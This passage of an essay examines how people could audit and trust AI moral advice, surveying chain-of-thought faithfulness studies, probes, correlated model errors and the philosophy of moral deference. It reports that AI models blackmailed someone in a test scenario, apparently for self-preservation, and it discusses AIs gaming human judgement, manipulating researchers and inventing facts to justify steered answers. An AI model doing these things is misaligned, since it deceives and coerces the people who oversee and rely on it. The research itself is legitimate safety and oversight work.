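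Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do philosophy in ways that people would endorse on reflection, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do so. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral concepts to a question such as whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People might still want to extend them in a way that is recognisably their own, although they could not say exactly what that way is. An AI might then make no logical mistake and still reach conclusions that people would reject however long they thought about them.

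Carlsmith is mainly concerned about philosophical mistakes by AIs that become permanent, perhaps through early decisions about settling space or governing the world. He doesn't think every philosophical mistake by an AI would be a disaster, since people make such mistakes all the time without disastrous results. He would first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to help work out how to trust AIs with the more delicate questions. But he thinks manipulation may need to be addressed sooner, because the AIs that help with this research may already be able to manipulate the researchers.

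### Whether AIs would make fewer mistakes than people

MacAskill took a more optimistic view in the comments on his forum post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), which is about preparing for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He suggested that people could work now to get AIs making progress on such problems months earlier. A critic replied that this could backfire badly, because people can only assess progress on these problems by human judgement, and gaming that judgement may be easier for AIs than making real progress.

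Another commenter asked MacAskill which of several positions he held. One was that if developers can train AIs to match the best human philosophers on familiar problems, there is no reason to expect the AIs to go wrong more often than people on unfamiliar ones. On this view, the conclusions human philosophers would reach aren't special, and people are more likely to make random mistakes. AIs also work faster, and the people who would otherwise make the decisions are far from the best human philosophers. The position also holds that Claude already has better values and reasons better about philosophy than the American president or the general public.

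When someone rejects an AI's moral advice because it might be mistaken, it is fair to ask who will decide instead and how often they are mistaken. But an AI's mistakes may be harder to correct if many people rely on the same model. The critic also pointed out that AIs could give different answers to different people, and asked what Grok tells Elon Musk about philosophy. If an AI adapts its moral views to its listener, it won't make up for the listener's poor judgement, however skilled it is at philosophy.

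The claim that human conclusions are nothing special conflicts with Carlsmith's view that people may reasonably want AIs to extend moral concepts in a human way. A moral realist would mainly care whether people or AIs are more likely to find the truth. But if moral truth depends on a person's own values, as in the alternative to realism that Street describes, an AI with different values could reason better than any philosopher and still give that person the wrong answer. Tests of philosophical skill would not settle this disagreement, because an AI could pass them all whichever view is right.

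### When nobody can fault the argument

Suppose the growth adviser argues that the region should aim for a billion people with an average welfare of 0.1, barely above the point where life is worth living. Total welfare would be 100 million units, compared with 80 million for 10 million people with an average of 8. The official finds this appalling, but neither the official nor the experts nor an opposing AI can find a flaw in the argument.

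Bentham's Bulldog allows that a conclusion can count against the reasoning behind it, since anyone who concludes that the Earth is flat must have made a serious mistake. But people have plenty of other evidence about the Earth's shape, whereas in ethics the only evidence against a conclusion may be that it seems wrong. Carlsmith explains that philosophers usually give such intuitions some weight and adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. That weight is limited, so a good enough argument can overturn an intuition.

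How good the argument has to be depends on how many things could be wrong with it. Suppose the official is at first 90 percent sure that the conclusion is false. The adviser offers a short argument with three premises, and the official is 95 percent sure of each. If the premises are treated as independent, there is an 86 percent chance that all three are true. If they are all true, the conclusion must be true as well, so the official has to rule out the case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. After rescaling the remaining probabilities, the official should be about 56 percent sure that the conclusion is false.

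If the argument instead has 100 steps and the official is 99 percent sure of each, the same calculation gives 85 percent. The long argument should hardly change the official's mind, even though each of its steps seems more certain. Not finding a flaw makes little difference unless the people looking would probably have found one. Barnes and Christiano's work suggests that in a long argument they often would not.

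The official's intuition also needs checking. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't visualise it, an error that superintelligent AIs might avoid. The official may be picturing one dreary life without grasping what a billion of them add up to. To test this, the official could compare one person at a welfare level of 8 with a hundred people at 0.1, whose total welfare is 10. If the single excellent life still seems better, trouble with large numbers probably doesn't explain the intuition. If the intuition disappears, the official has less reason to trust it in the original case.

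Intuitions have been badly wrong before. Many people in Aristotle's Athens would presumably have found it absurd to conclude that slavery should end, but they could have understood the case against it without relying on a step that only a superior mind could check. An official who rejects a short, clear argument because its conclusion is unwelcome may be making the same mistake as those Athenians. If the official can't follow the argument at all, it makes more sense to doubt the argument before the intuition.

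The official can also ask the adviser, or preferably a rival AI, to argue just as carefully for the opposite conclusion. If nobody can fault that argument either, at least one of the two contains a mistake that nobody can find. The official has then learned very little from either argument, and the intuition may be the best evidence available. But if several capable AIs try hard to defend the opposite conclusion and the official can see a flaw in every attempt, the official should start to take the appalling conclusion seriously.

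## Repeating and varying the reasoning

An official faced with an argument that nobody can fault could have the work repeated, as scientists do with a surprising result. The easiest way is to ask the same model the same question again. If the growth adviser recommends the larger population in 97 of 100 runs, the recommendation did not depend on a chance selection of tokens. But an adviser with orders to favour growth would be just as consistent. Comparing its answers with those of a different model could reveal the bias, just as a second thermometer can reveal that the first always reads two degrees too high.

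A repeat can therefore reveal a bias only if the auditor changes something. The auditor could change the transcript partway through, compare it with readings from inside the model, ask other models the same question, or test the adviser on questions with known answers.

### Taking a step out of the argument

If a consideration in the transcript produced the verdict, removing it should sometimes change the verdict. Letting the model continue reasoning is a better test than deleting the sentence and demanding an immediate answer, because the model might have written the same thing a little later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on 20 transcripts, averaging 144 sentences, in which a small version of DeepSeek-R1 worked on hard mathematics problems. The model wrote the rest of the transcript 100 times from each sentence onwards. The researchers then compared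 the final answers in runs that kept the sentence with those in runs where the model wrote something with a different meaning.

A few sentences, called thought anchors, had far more influence than the rest. In most of these, the model made a plan or reversed an earlier step. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less, probably because the plan had already determined which ones the model would need.

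The official could try this on the sentence in which the adviser adopts total welfare. The model would continue the reasoning 100 times from that sentence and 100 times from an alternative it had written itself, such as one adopting average welfare. If it recommended growth in 90 of the first set and 20 of the second, the choice of principle had a large effect on the recommendation. If the figures were 90 and 85, the recommendation depended mostly on something else.

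In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a scenario in which AI models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. The transcripts of four open-weight models included lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take to be the motive. These lines had almost no effect on whether the model went on to blackmail. Self-preservation was also the easiest idea to remove. It usually stayed out of the transcript after one to four attempts, while other ideas often came back later. Sentences that set out the plan had more influence, so the most striking moral statement in a transcript may be one of the least important.

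The same researchers traced how an unmentioned hint affects an answer. They chose 40 questions on which a hint had swayed a model and, for each question, a transcript that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the opening part of the transcript, and let it finish. The more of the transcript they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible. The model also wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction, 30 percent less often when it had seen the hint.

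An instruction to favour growth could work in the same way, and a critic might find nothing to object to in any one sentence. Someone who could compare many runs with and without the instruction would be more likely to see its effect.

This kind of testing takes a lot of computation. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of a 144-sentence transcript produces about as much text as 7,200 full transcripts, since the average continuation is half as long as the original. If the adviser's ten-million-word inquiry contains 500,000 sentences, testing them all would produce as much text as 25 million such inquiries. The auditor would have to choose a few steps to test, and could easily miss the one that mattered.

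A test that takes less compute makes small changes to the numbers in a step and measures how much the model's confidence in its original answer moves. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested each step once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps also altered, then averaged the two effects. On a set of mathematics problems, the average effect was half a percentage point or less for more than 30 percent of the steps written by the large model Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 percent of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. In some of them, the model appears to be checking its own work.

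But a step can have no measurable effect and still be a real reason. If the adviser has five independent reasons for a conclusion, and any one of them would be enough, removing one changes nothing. Conclusions with many separate supports are easiest to defend in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' form of debate, yet a test that removes one support at a time would make it look as if none of them mattered. The auditor would have to remove reasons in combination, and there are 31 possible combinations for five reasons and more than a million for twenty.

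### Edits that change what they measure

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, describes a further problem. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in short written steps. They then altered a digit in one step and checked whether the next number changed to match. On average, it did so only 39 percent of the time. At the last step, the model only had to copy a sum it had already written, but about half the time it gave the original sum instead of the altered one. The model seemed to have worked out the answer at least partly in some way other than through the written steps.

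The edit itself was part of the explanation, because the model apparently draws less on a step that contains an error. An edit can therefore make a step look unimportant even if the model would normally have relied on it. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to determine how much it draws on each earlier token. At one step, the model followed the altered number 21 percent of the time. When the researchers forced it to use attention patterns recorded from unedited runs, it did so 73 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for patterns from other edited runs.

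Suppose an auditor inserts a sentence in favour of average welfare into the adviser's transcript, and the recommendation stays the same. The principle may have no influence on the recommendation, or the sentence may have had no effect because it did not fit the rest of the transcript. Macar and colleagues found something similar when they studied blackmail by a model. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect, but sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely.

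Resampling is therefore the safer method, but it limits the auditor to alternatives the model might have written. If the adviser never considers average welfare in a thousand runs, resampling cannot show what the adviser would have concluded had it done so.

It is unclear how far the Brown result extends to ethics. The model could do these sums without writing anything, and a wrong digit is plainly an error. An altered moral premise may look reasonable in context, and the model might then have no reason to ignore it.

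### Answers that come before the reasoning

An auditor with a copy of the model can also record the numbers inside it as it works. Researchers often interpret these numbers with a probe, a simple program that learns to use them to predict something about the model, such as its eventual answer.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used probes to predict five small models' answers just before the models began to reason. One of the four tasks was to judge whether a social behaviour was acceptable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.99 on this task and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic problems. Writing out the reasoning improved one model's accuracy on logic problems by 24 percentage points, but it never changed accuracy on the social task by more than three.

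The researchers then pushed the models' internal states towards the opposite answer during reasoning. The models often switched answers, and some invented facts to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes the same behaviour in three families of models, though it was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

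An answer can be predictable before it is settled. You can predict a good deal about what a vegetarian friend will order, even though they will read the menu before deciding. Altering a model's internal state gives stronger evidence than prediction because it can show that the state affects the answer. But when Cox and colleagues tried this on a reasoning model, its answers seldom changed. Their main results come from models much smaller and older than the ones people would ask for moral advice.

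*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On general-knowledge questions, a probe could usually identify the final answer near the start of the transcript, long before another AI could by reading the text. On graduate-level science questions, R1's text revealed the answer at almost the same rate as the probe did. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the probe and the text was smaller on the science questions but still considerable.

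Visible changes of mind, such as backtracking, appeared almost only in transcripts where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. An auditor could therefore check the probe when the adviser writes that it has abandoned a principle. If the prediction doesn't shift anywhere in the transcript, the adviser may not have actually changed its mind.

Studies of decisions about what to do, which are closer to advice than quiz questions are, have had mixed results on whether a model decides before it reasons. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict whether a model would use a software tool before it had written any reasoning. Altering the model's internal state reversed 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the reversal in its transcript. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a probe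 scored 0.64 to 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, hardly better than a prediction from the input text. It reached 0.98 only at the end, when it may have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written down.

So an auditor would have to test the particular model on questions like the one at issue. The social-behaviour task is the closest of these to ethics, and its results suggest that models often reach simple moral verdicts before writing out the reasoning. That would be a good reason to read such a transcript only as an argument for the verdict. But even if a probe showed that the adviser had settled on growth before writing anything, the cause could still be the operator's instruction, a bias from training, or a quick and sound comparison of the two totals.

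### When several models agree

Scientists trust a result more when a different laboratory gets it with different equipment. The nearest equivalent for a moral question is to ask models from several companies. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes independently.

If three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of cases. If half of each model's errors instead have a cause that affects all three at once, that cause alone makes all three wrong in 10 percent of cases, and coincidence adds about 0.1 percent. When the models are unanimous, the chance that they are wrong is about 1.5 percent in the first case and 14 percent in the second. A single model would be wrong 20 percent of the time, so in the second case agreement from the other two adds little.

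The errors in that second case have a correlation of about 0.44, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a higher error correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two AI responses was better. The three models were right 92 percent of the time on average, but by a standard statistical formula they provided only as much independent information as 1.4 judges. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority verdict was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less than the models' individual average of 71 percent.

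The formula divides the number of models, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39. The nine models were therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable minority readings.

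Earlier work found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors, as were accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, below the best single model's score of about 90 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent of the questions.

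Forecasting produces even higher correlations, but they are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since even two ideal forecasters would both be wrong when something unlikely happened. The paper also suggests that the models make similar errors because they learn from much of the same public text and companies train them in similar ways to be helpful. Both explanations would apply to ethics as well.

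Researchers can measure agreement on moral questions without knowing the right answers, which they would need to calculate an error correlation. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to several models and five human annotators, with three annotators judging each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on 91 percent of verdicts, and the people agreed with one another on 88 percent. The difference was much larger for reasons. When explaining why an everyday action was wrong, annotators could choose from ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping. On a measure where 1 means choosing exactly the same principles, the three models scored 0.69 with one another and the people scored 0.42. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) also found a narrow range in models' reasons. Ten values made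 up 82 percent of those the models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35 percent of theirs.

The models might agree because they have learned the same moral truths or because they have absorbed the same mistakes from the same writing, and a reader can't tell which from their agreement alone. The correlations measured on other subjects suggest that a unanimous moral verdict from three leading models should count as little more than one opinion.

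Human experts share assumptions too, and moral philosophers have mostly read the same books. But people seem to be more independent than models, at least in Kohli's data, where the same kind of calculation gave a value of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. An auditor could look for more independent models, perhaps ones trained on the writing of different moral traditions, though this might reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues roughly doubled the independent information from six leading models by adding five small ones, but the mixed group's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

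Disagreement may be more useful than agreement. If such similar models reach opposite verdicts on the two population plans, the auditor can look for the first point where their arguments differ and resample from there.

### Judging an adviser by its other answers

People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow because the experts have been right before. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman discusses how people could know when to trust AI advice on contested subjects, including philosophy. If someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends rules that favour OpenAI, they have good reason to be suspicious. Shulman thinks progress on such subjects is possible because some people are measurably better than others at tasks like forecasting, though politicians and the public may struggle to identify them.

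Bentham's Bulldog describes Shulman's plan to use such differences. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, another to simple theories, and another to fitting the data closely. They might also differ in whether they give more weight to intuitions about particular cases or about general principles. People would test all of them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put moral questions to the AIs that did best, perhaps combining the views of several.

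The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a theory in 2018 that would support this kind of trust. They were writing about computer simulations, which can involve far too many steps for a person to follow. According to their "computational reliabilism", researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's result without seeing how it was reached, if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from testing the program and comparing its output with measurements, from checking that results hold when the assumptions change, from a history of earlier successes and failures, and from expert judgement.

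A weather model can match measurements, have expert support, give stable results when varied, and build a good track record. A moral adviser's verdicts can't be compared with measurements, and experts disagree on moral questions. An auditor can check whether a verdict survives rewording or a change of model, but this check would miss a bias shared across the wordings and models. The adviser's track record is also hard to use because nobody can say which of its past moral verdicts were correct. Shulman proposes filling this gap with its track record in other subjects.

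### Whether success carries over to ethics

Bentham's Bulldog objects that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about ethics. Scientists may succeed mostly by finding simple theories that fit the data, while getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

Suppose one AI strongly prefers simple theories and another gives more weight to judgements about particular cases. The first does better in physics, so people choose it as their moral adviser. They ask it whether a billion lives at a welfare of 0.1 are better than 10 million at 8. It says yes because the billion lives have more total welfare, and ranking outcomes by total welfare is a simple principle that covers every case. The second AI would have said no. The first was the right choice only if moral truth is also simple, and no result in physics is evidence about whether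 it is. If the philosophers whom Queloz draws on are right that moral truths are largely unsystematic, people who choose an adviser by its success in physics might reject the better moral reasoner because it gives more weight to particular cases.

In reply, Bentham's Bulldog argues that the plan comes about as close to assurance as people can get. If excellent reasoning in every other subject is not enough, it is hard to see what would be. Superintelligent AIs might also have better starting intuitions than people, because they would be free of common biases. The first argument is a reason to prefer the plan to the alternatives, but even the best available method could be too unreliable for an irreversible decision.

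In a comment on Forethought's site, a reader of the essay offers a better reply. People can adjust for how ethics differs from science, rather than assume that success carries over unchanged, and they can ask whether an AI's basic rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. A response in the same discussion suggests testing the AIs on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. That would rule out an AI that approved of torture for fun, but it would be less help in choosing among the rest, since serious candidates would probably all pass the easy cases and disagree about the hard ones.

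Researchers could test part of the objection directly by finding which ways of reasoning give the best results in mathematics and physics, then checking whether the same ones do best at forecasting or history. If success did not carry over even between subjects with checkable answers, there would be little reason to expect it to carry over to ethics. It is discouraging that mathematical ability was not linked to MOREBENCH scores, although those scores measured the quality of moral reasoning and not whether the verdicts were right.

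The plan looks more promising if moral truth depends on people's own values. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we can check what people would care about in other circumstances. An AI could predict how a group's views on population will change after a month of discussion, and the group could then hold the discussion and compare the result with the prediction. A good record of such predictions would be relevant to ethics in a way that a good record in physics is not, though it would cover only as much reflection as people had time for.

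Much of a typical moral recommendation is also factual. An adviser with an excellent forecasting record deserves some trust when it predicts that average welfare in the larger population will be 5. But the record has to come from the adviser as its operator configured it, because the same model without the instruction to favour growth might have forecast 3.5. Even with the instruction, the adviser could forecast elections and harvests well for years because growth was never at stake in those questions, so that record would not show whether the instruction skews its welfare forecasts.

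## Whether an audited record gives people reason to accept the conclusion

Suppose the operator removes the instruction to favour growth, and the adviser still recommends the larger population. Independent experts with access to a complete deposit audit the transcript and find no fault. Most of the region's residents will never read any of it. They may wonder whether they now have reason to believe the larger population is better. They may also wonder whether to go along with the plan, which is a separate question, since people often obey laws they think are mistaken.

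### Taking a moral claim on trust

It seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so than to believe that a bridge is safe because an engineer inspected it. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills described a woman, Eleanor, who takes her friend's word about meat instead of thinking the matter through. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, if her friend is reliable. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which would let her explain in her own words why it is wrong and work out what the same reasons imply for a similar case. If she gives up meat, she does so on her friend's word and not for the reasons that make giving it up right. Hills concludes that adults have strong reasons not to defer on moral questions, though she accepts probable exceptions.

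Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) concerns cases in which someone adopts an adviser's moral view even though the adviser has no extra factual information. Such deference seems strange, which McGrath finds puzzling for moral realists. If moral facts are much like other facts, relying on an expert about them should seem no stranger than relying on one about geology. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference looks suspicious because deferring to a peer, someone no more likely to be right than you are, looks suspicious on any subject. If so, people should feel less uneasy about deferring to an AI that was plainly better at ethics than they were.

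In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch defends deference on the grounds that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose an official has a 30 percent chance of choosing wrongly alone and a 10 percent chance if they follow an adviser. Deciding alone would triple the risk to everyone affected. He concludes that deferring is sometimes morally required and even admirable. He agrees that it still seems fishy, and he does not dismiss that feeling as a mistake.

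Enoch's argument is hard to reject when the official's errors would harm other people. But it depends on the adviser's 10 percent, and an audit that finds no fault does not establish that figure. Experts' arguments for opposite sides of the MOREBENCH dilemmas scored about equally well, so a faultless transcript could accompany either answer.

### When a transcript can replace deference

A resident who follows the adviser's argument and accepts it on its merits is no longer deferring. Hills's account suggests a way to test this. Unlike a resident who remembers only the recommendation, one who understands the case for the larger population can explain that it depends on total welfare, and will see that a new forecast of 3.5 for average welfare would reverse it.

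The transcript does not have to be faithful for this purpose. If the argument is sound, someone who grasps it understands why the conclusion is true, even if the model reached it another way. Faithfulness matters more to residents who can't follow the argument, because they are relying on the adviser's judgement. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that deference can be a step towards understanding, as it apparently is in a child's moral education. Residents might accept the conclusion provisionally and work through the reasons later.

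A transcript can also reduce how much people have to take on trust. The forecast that average welfare will be 5 is a factual claim, and relying on an expert for it is no stranger than relying on the bridge engineer. Residents could accept the forecast from the auditors and judge the principle of total welfare for themselves. But if the principle comes from a theory that takes years to understand, the auditors may understand it, while everyone else will have to defer to them.

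### How lay people can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who can't settle a question could reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five sources of evidence:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals of the experts by others who can judge expertise, including formal credentials.
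4. Evidence of interests and biases.
5. The experts' track records.

A novice who can't assess two experts' arguments still has some reason to think that one knows more if that expert answers every objection and the other never manages to. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide to expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. They are an even poorer guide to what a language model knows, because it can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection. Residents would learn more by finding out whether informed critics dropped their objections after reading the replies.

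A second expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence for the guru's opinion, because they would agree just as readily if it were false.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement among non-independent experts can still be worth something. For example, if a follower chose a guru carefully, that choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Language models did not choose the writing they learned from, so this argument gives little reason to trust their agreement, and their shared errors are a reason to give that agreement limited weight.

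Credentials raise the question of who is competent to award them. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs the authorities consider fundamental. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how this could go wrong with MedEthEx, an early program for giving medical ethics advice. To train the program, a medical ethicist rates how strongly four duties, such as respect for autonomy, bear on each possible response to a case, then chooses the right response. The program needs one answer per case, so it cannot learn from two ethicists who disagree, and it approximates whichever ethicist trained it. A certificate for moral advisers might likewise show only that an adviser agrees with the people who issued it.

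Residents could make better use of evidence about interests. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38 percent of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. People can see why that difference matters without understanding oncology. Similarly, residents who learned that the adviser's operator earns more in a larger region could take this into account without studying population ethics.

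A bias that a whole field shares is harder for outsiders to detect. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. One explanation it considers is that utilitarian arithmetic is easier to put into practice than respect for personal rights. Comparing versions can reveal such a shift, but not which version gave better advice.

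Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 only someone with specialised knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore learn that an expert was right about things the novice couldn't have known when the expert predicted them. The forecast of average welfare can be checked in this way once the new residents exist and can report how their lives are going, but the claim that total welfare matters more than average welfare can't be.

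Goldman's list is for novices, who have no opinions on the subject they feel able to rely on. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that it makes sense for them to assess the experts instead of the question because training gives experts a significant advantage. That advantage is less clear in ethics, where the order of the cases influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Residents who find the adviser's principle repugnant have no obvious reason to set that reaction aside just because they are not experts.

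### How people rate AI moral advice

People already think well of moral advice from AI. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the ratings differed significantly on every measure except nuance.

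Ratings of moral reasoning may partly reflect how it is written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing the source. The raters preferred GPT-4's evaluations, but undergraduates had written the human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes the preference to style, as its title indicates.

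In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. In a pilot with members of the public, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy, participants who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57 percent of the time. In the main experiment, with 642 people, 72.6 percent of those who had seen no advice said they would prefer a human expert to an AI. Among the other participants, who read both pieces of advice, 53.2 percent preferred Appiah's when the sources were labelled and 46.3 percent when they weren't. Part of the drop from 72.6 to 53.2 percent may come from the wording, because the first group said whose advice they would want and the others said which advice was more useful.

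These results show that reluctance to take moral advice from an AI is unlikely to protect people for long once they have read some. They don't show that the advice was right, because participants rated how useful or correct it seemed, and Appiah's opinion doesn't prove which answer is right.

### Displayed reasoning and misplaced trust

If residents do look at the transcript, it may make them trust the adviser more without helping them tell good advice from bad. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI without improving their decisions, and citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

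*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to science and mathematics problems were correct. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants, and half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
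|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Answer and transcript | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The transcript made people more willing to accept right answers and didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones, so the paper's abstract is too harsh in describing transcripts as persuasive but not informative. With only 25 people per condition, the differences are also uncertain. But participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they judged answers less accurately when they found the transcript helpful. When they said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent and 67 percent when they said it hadn't.

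Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to neglect what they know and the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions from candidates' ratings for education and experience, with advice from an AI. Later they also gave participants a rating for personality fit and told them that the AI did not have it. With this extra information, participants who saw only the AI's recommendations improved by 18.2 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for those who also saw brief reasoning and 15.0 points for those who saw extensive reasoning. Trusting the AI more had slightly improved participants' accuracy before they had the extra rating, but it became harmful when they knew something important that the AI did not. Residents might similarly know how much a valley means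 to the people who would have to leave it.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a moral audit. The researchers showed 800 people an AI's reasoning and verdict about a moral situation, leaving some of the reasoning intact and altering the rest. Participants reported an error in 69 percent of the cases with a planted contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39 percent of those with a missing premise or step. They also reported errors in about 16 percent of the intact reasoning. At these rates, if a fifth of moral transcripts lacked a critical step, a transcript in which one of these readers found nothing wrong would still have about a 15 percent chance of lacking such a step.

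People who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the AI and to report fewer errors. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement discourages scrutiny, but finding an error could instead have given people a reason to disagree, and participants answered the question about errors first. The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned tone at random. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the AI.

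Publishing the transcript by itself would therefore be a poor way to inform residents. They would probably do better with a short statement of the argument beside the strongest objections to it, written by someone other than the operator. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a similar format, which presented the case for and against, led people to accept fewer wrong answers than anything else the researchers showed them.

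### Reasons that people can contest

Governments regularly impose decisions on people who disagree with them, and many philosophers believe governments owe those people reasons. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required principles of justice to be public, so that all citizens could know which principles their society follows. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, had allowed that it might sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong to recommend openly. On Rawls's view, a principle that works only if the people living under it never learn of it could not be a principle of justice for their society, even if an AI had an excellent argument for it.

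A court's public reasons can be valuable even when they don't record how the judge reached the decision. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in 1929 that he studied a case, waited for a hunch about the right result and worked out the justification when he wrote his opinion. As a causal record, such an opinion is a post hoc rationalisation. But the losing side can still attack its reasons on appeal, a higher court can overturn the decision if those reasons fail, and later litigants can hold the court to the rule it announced.

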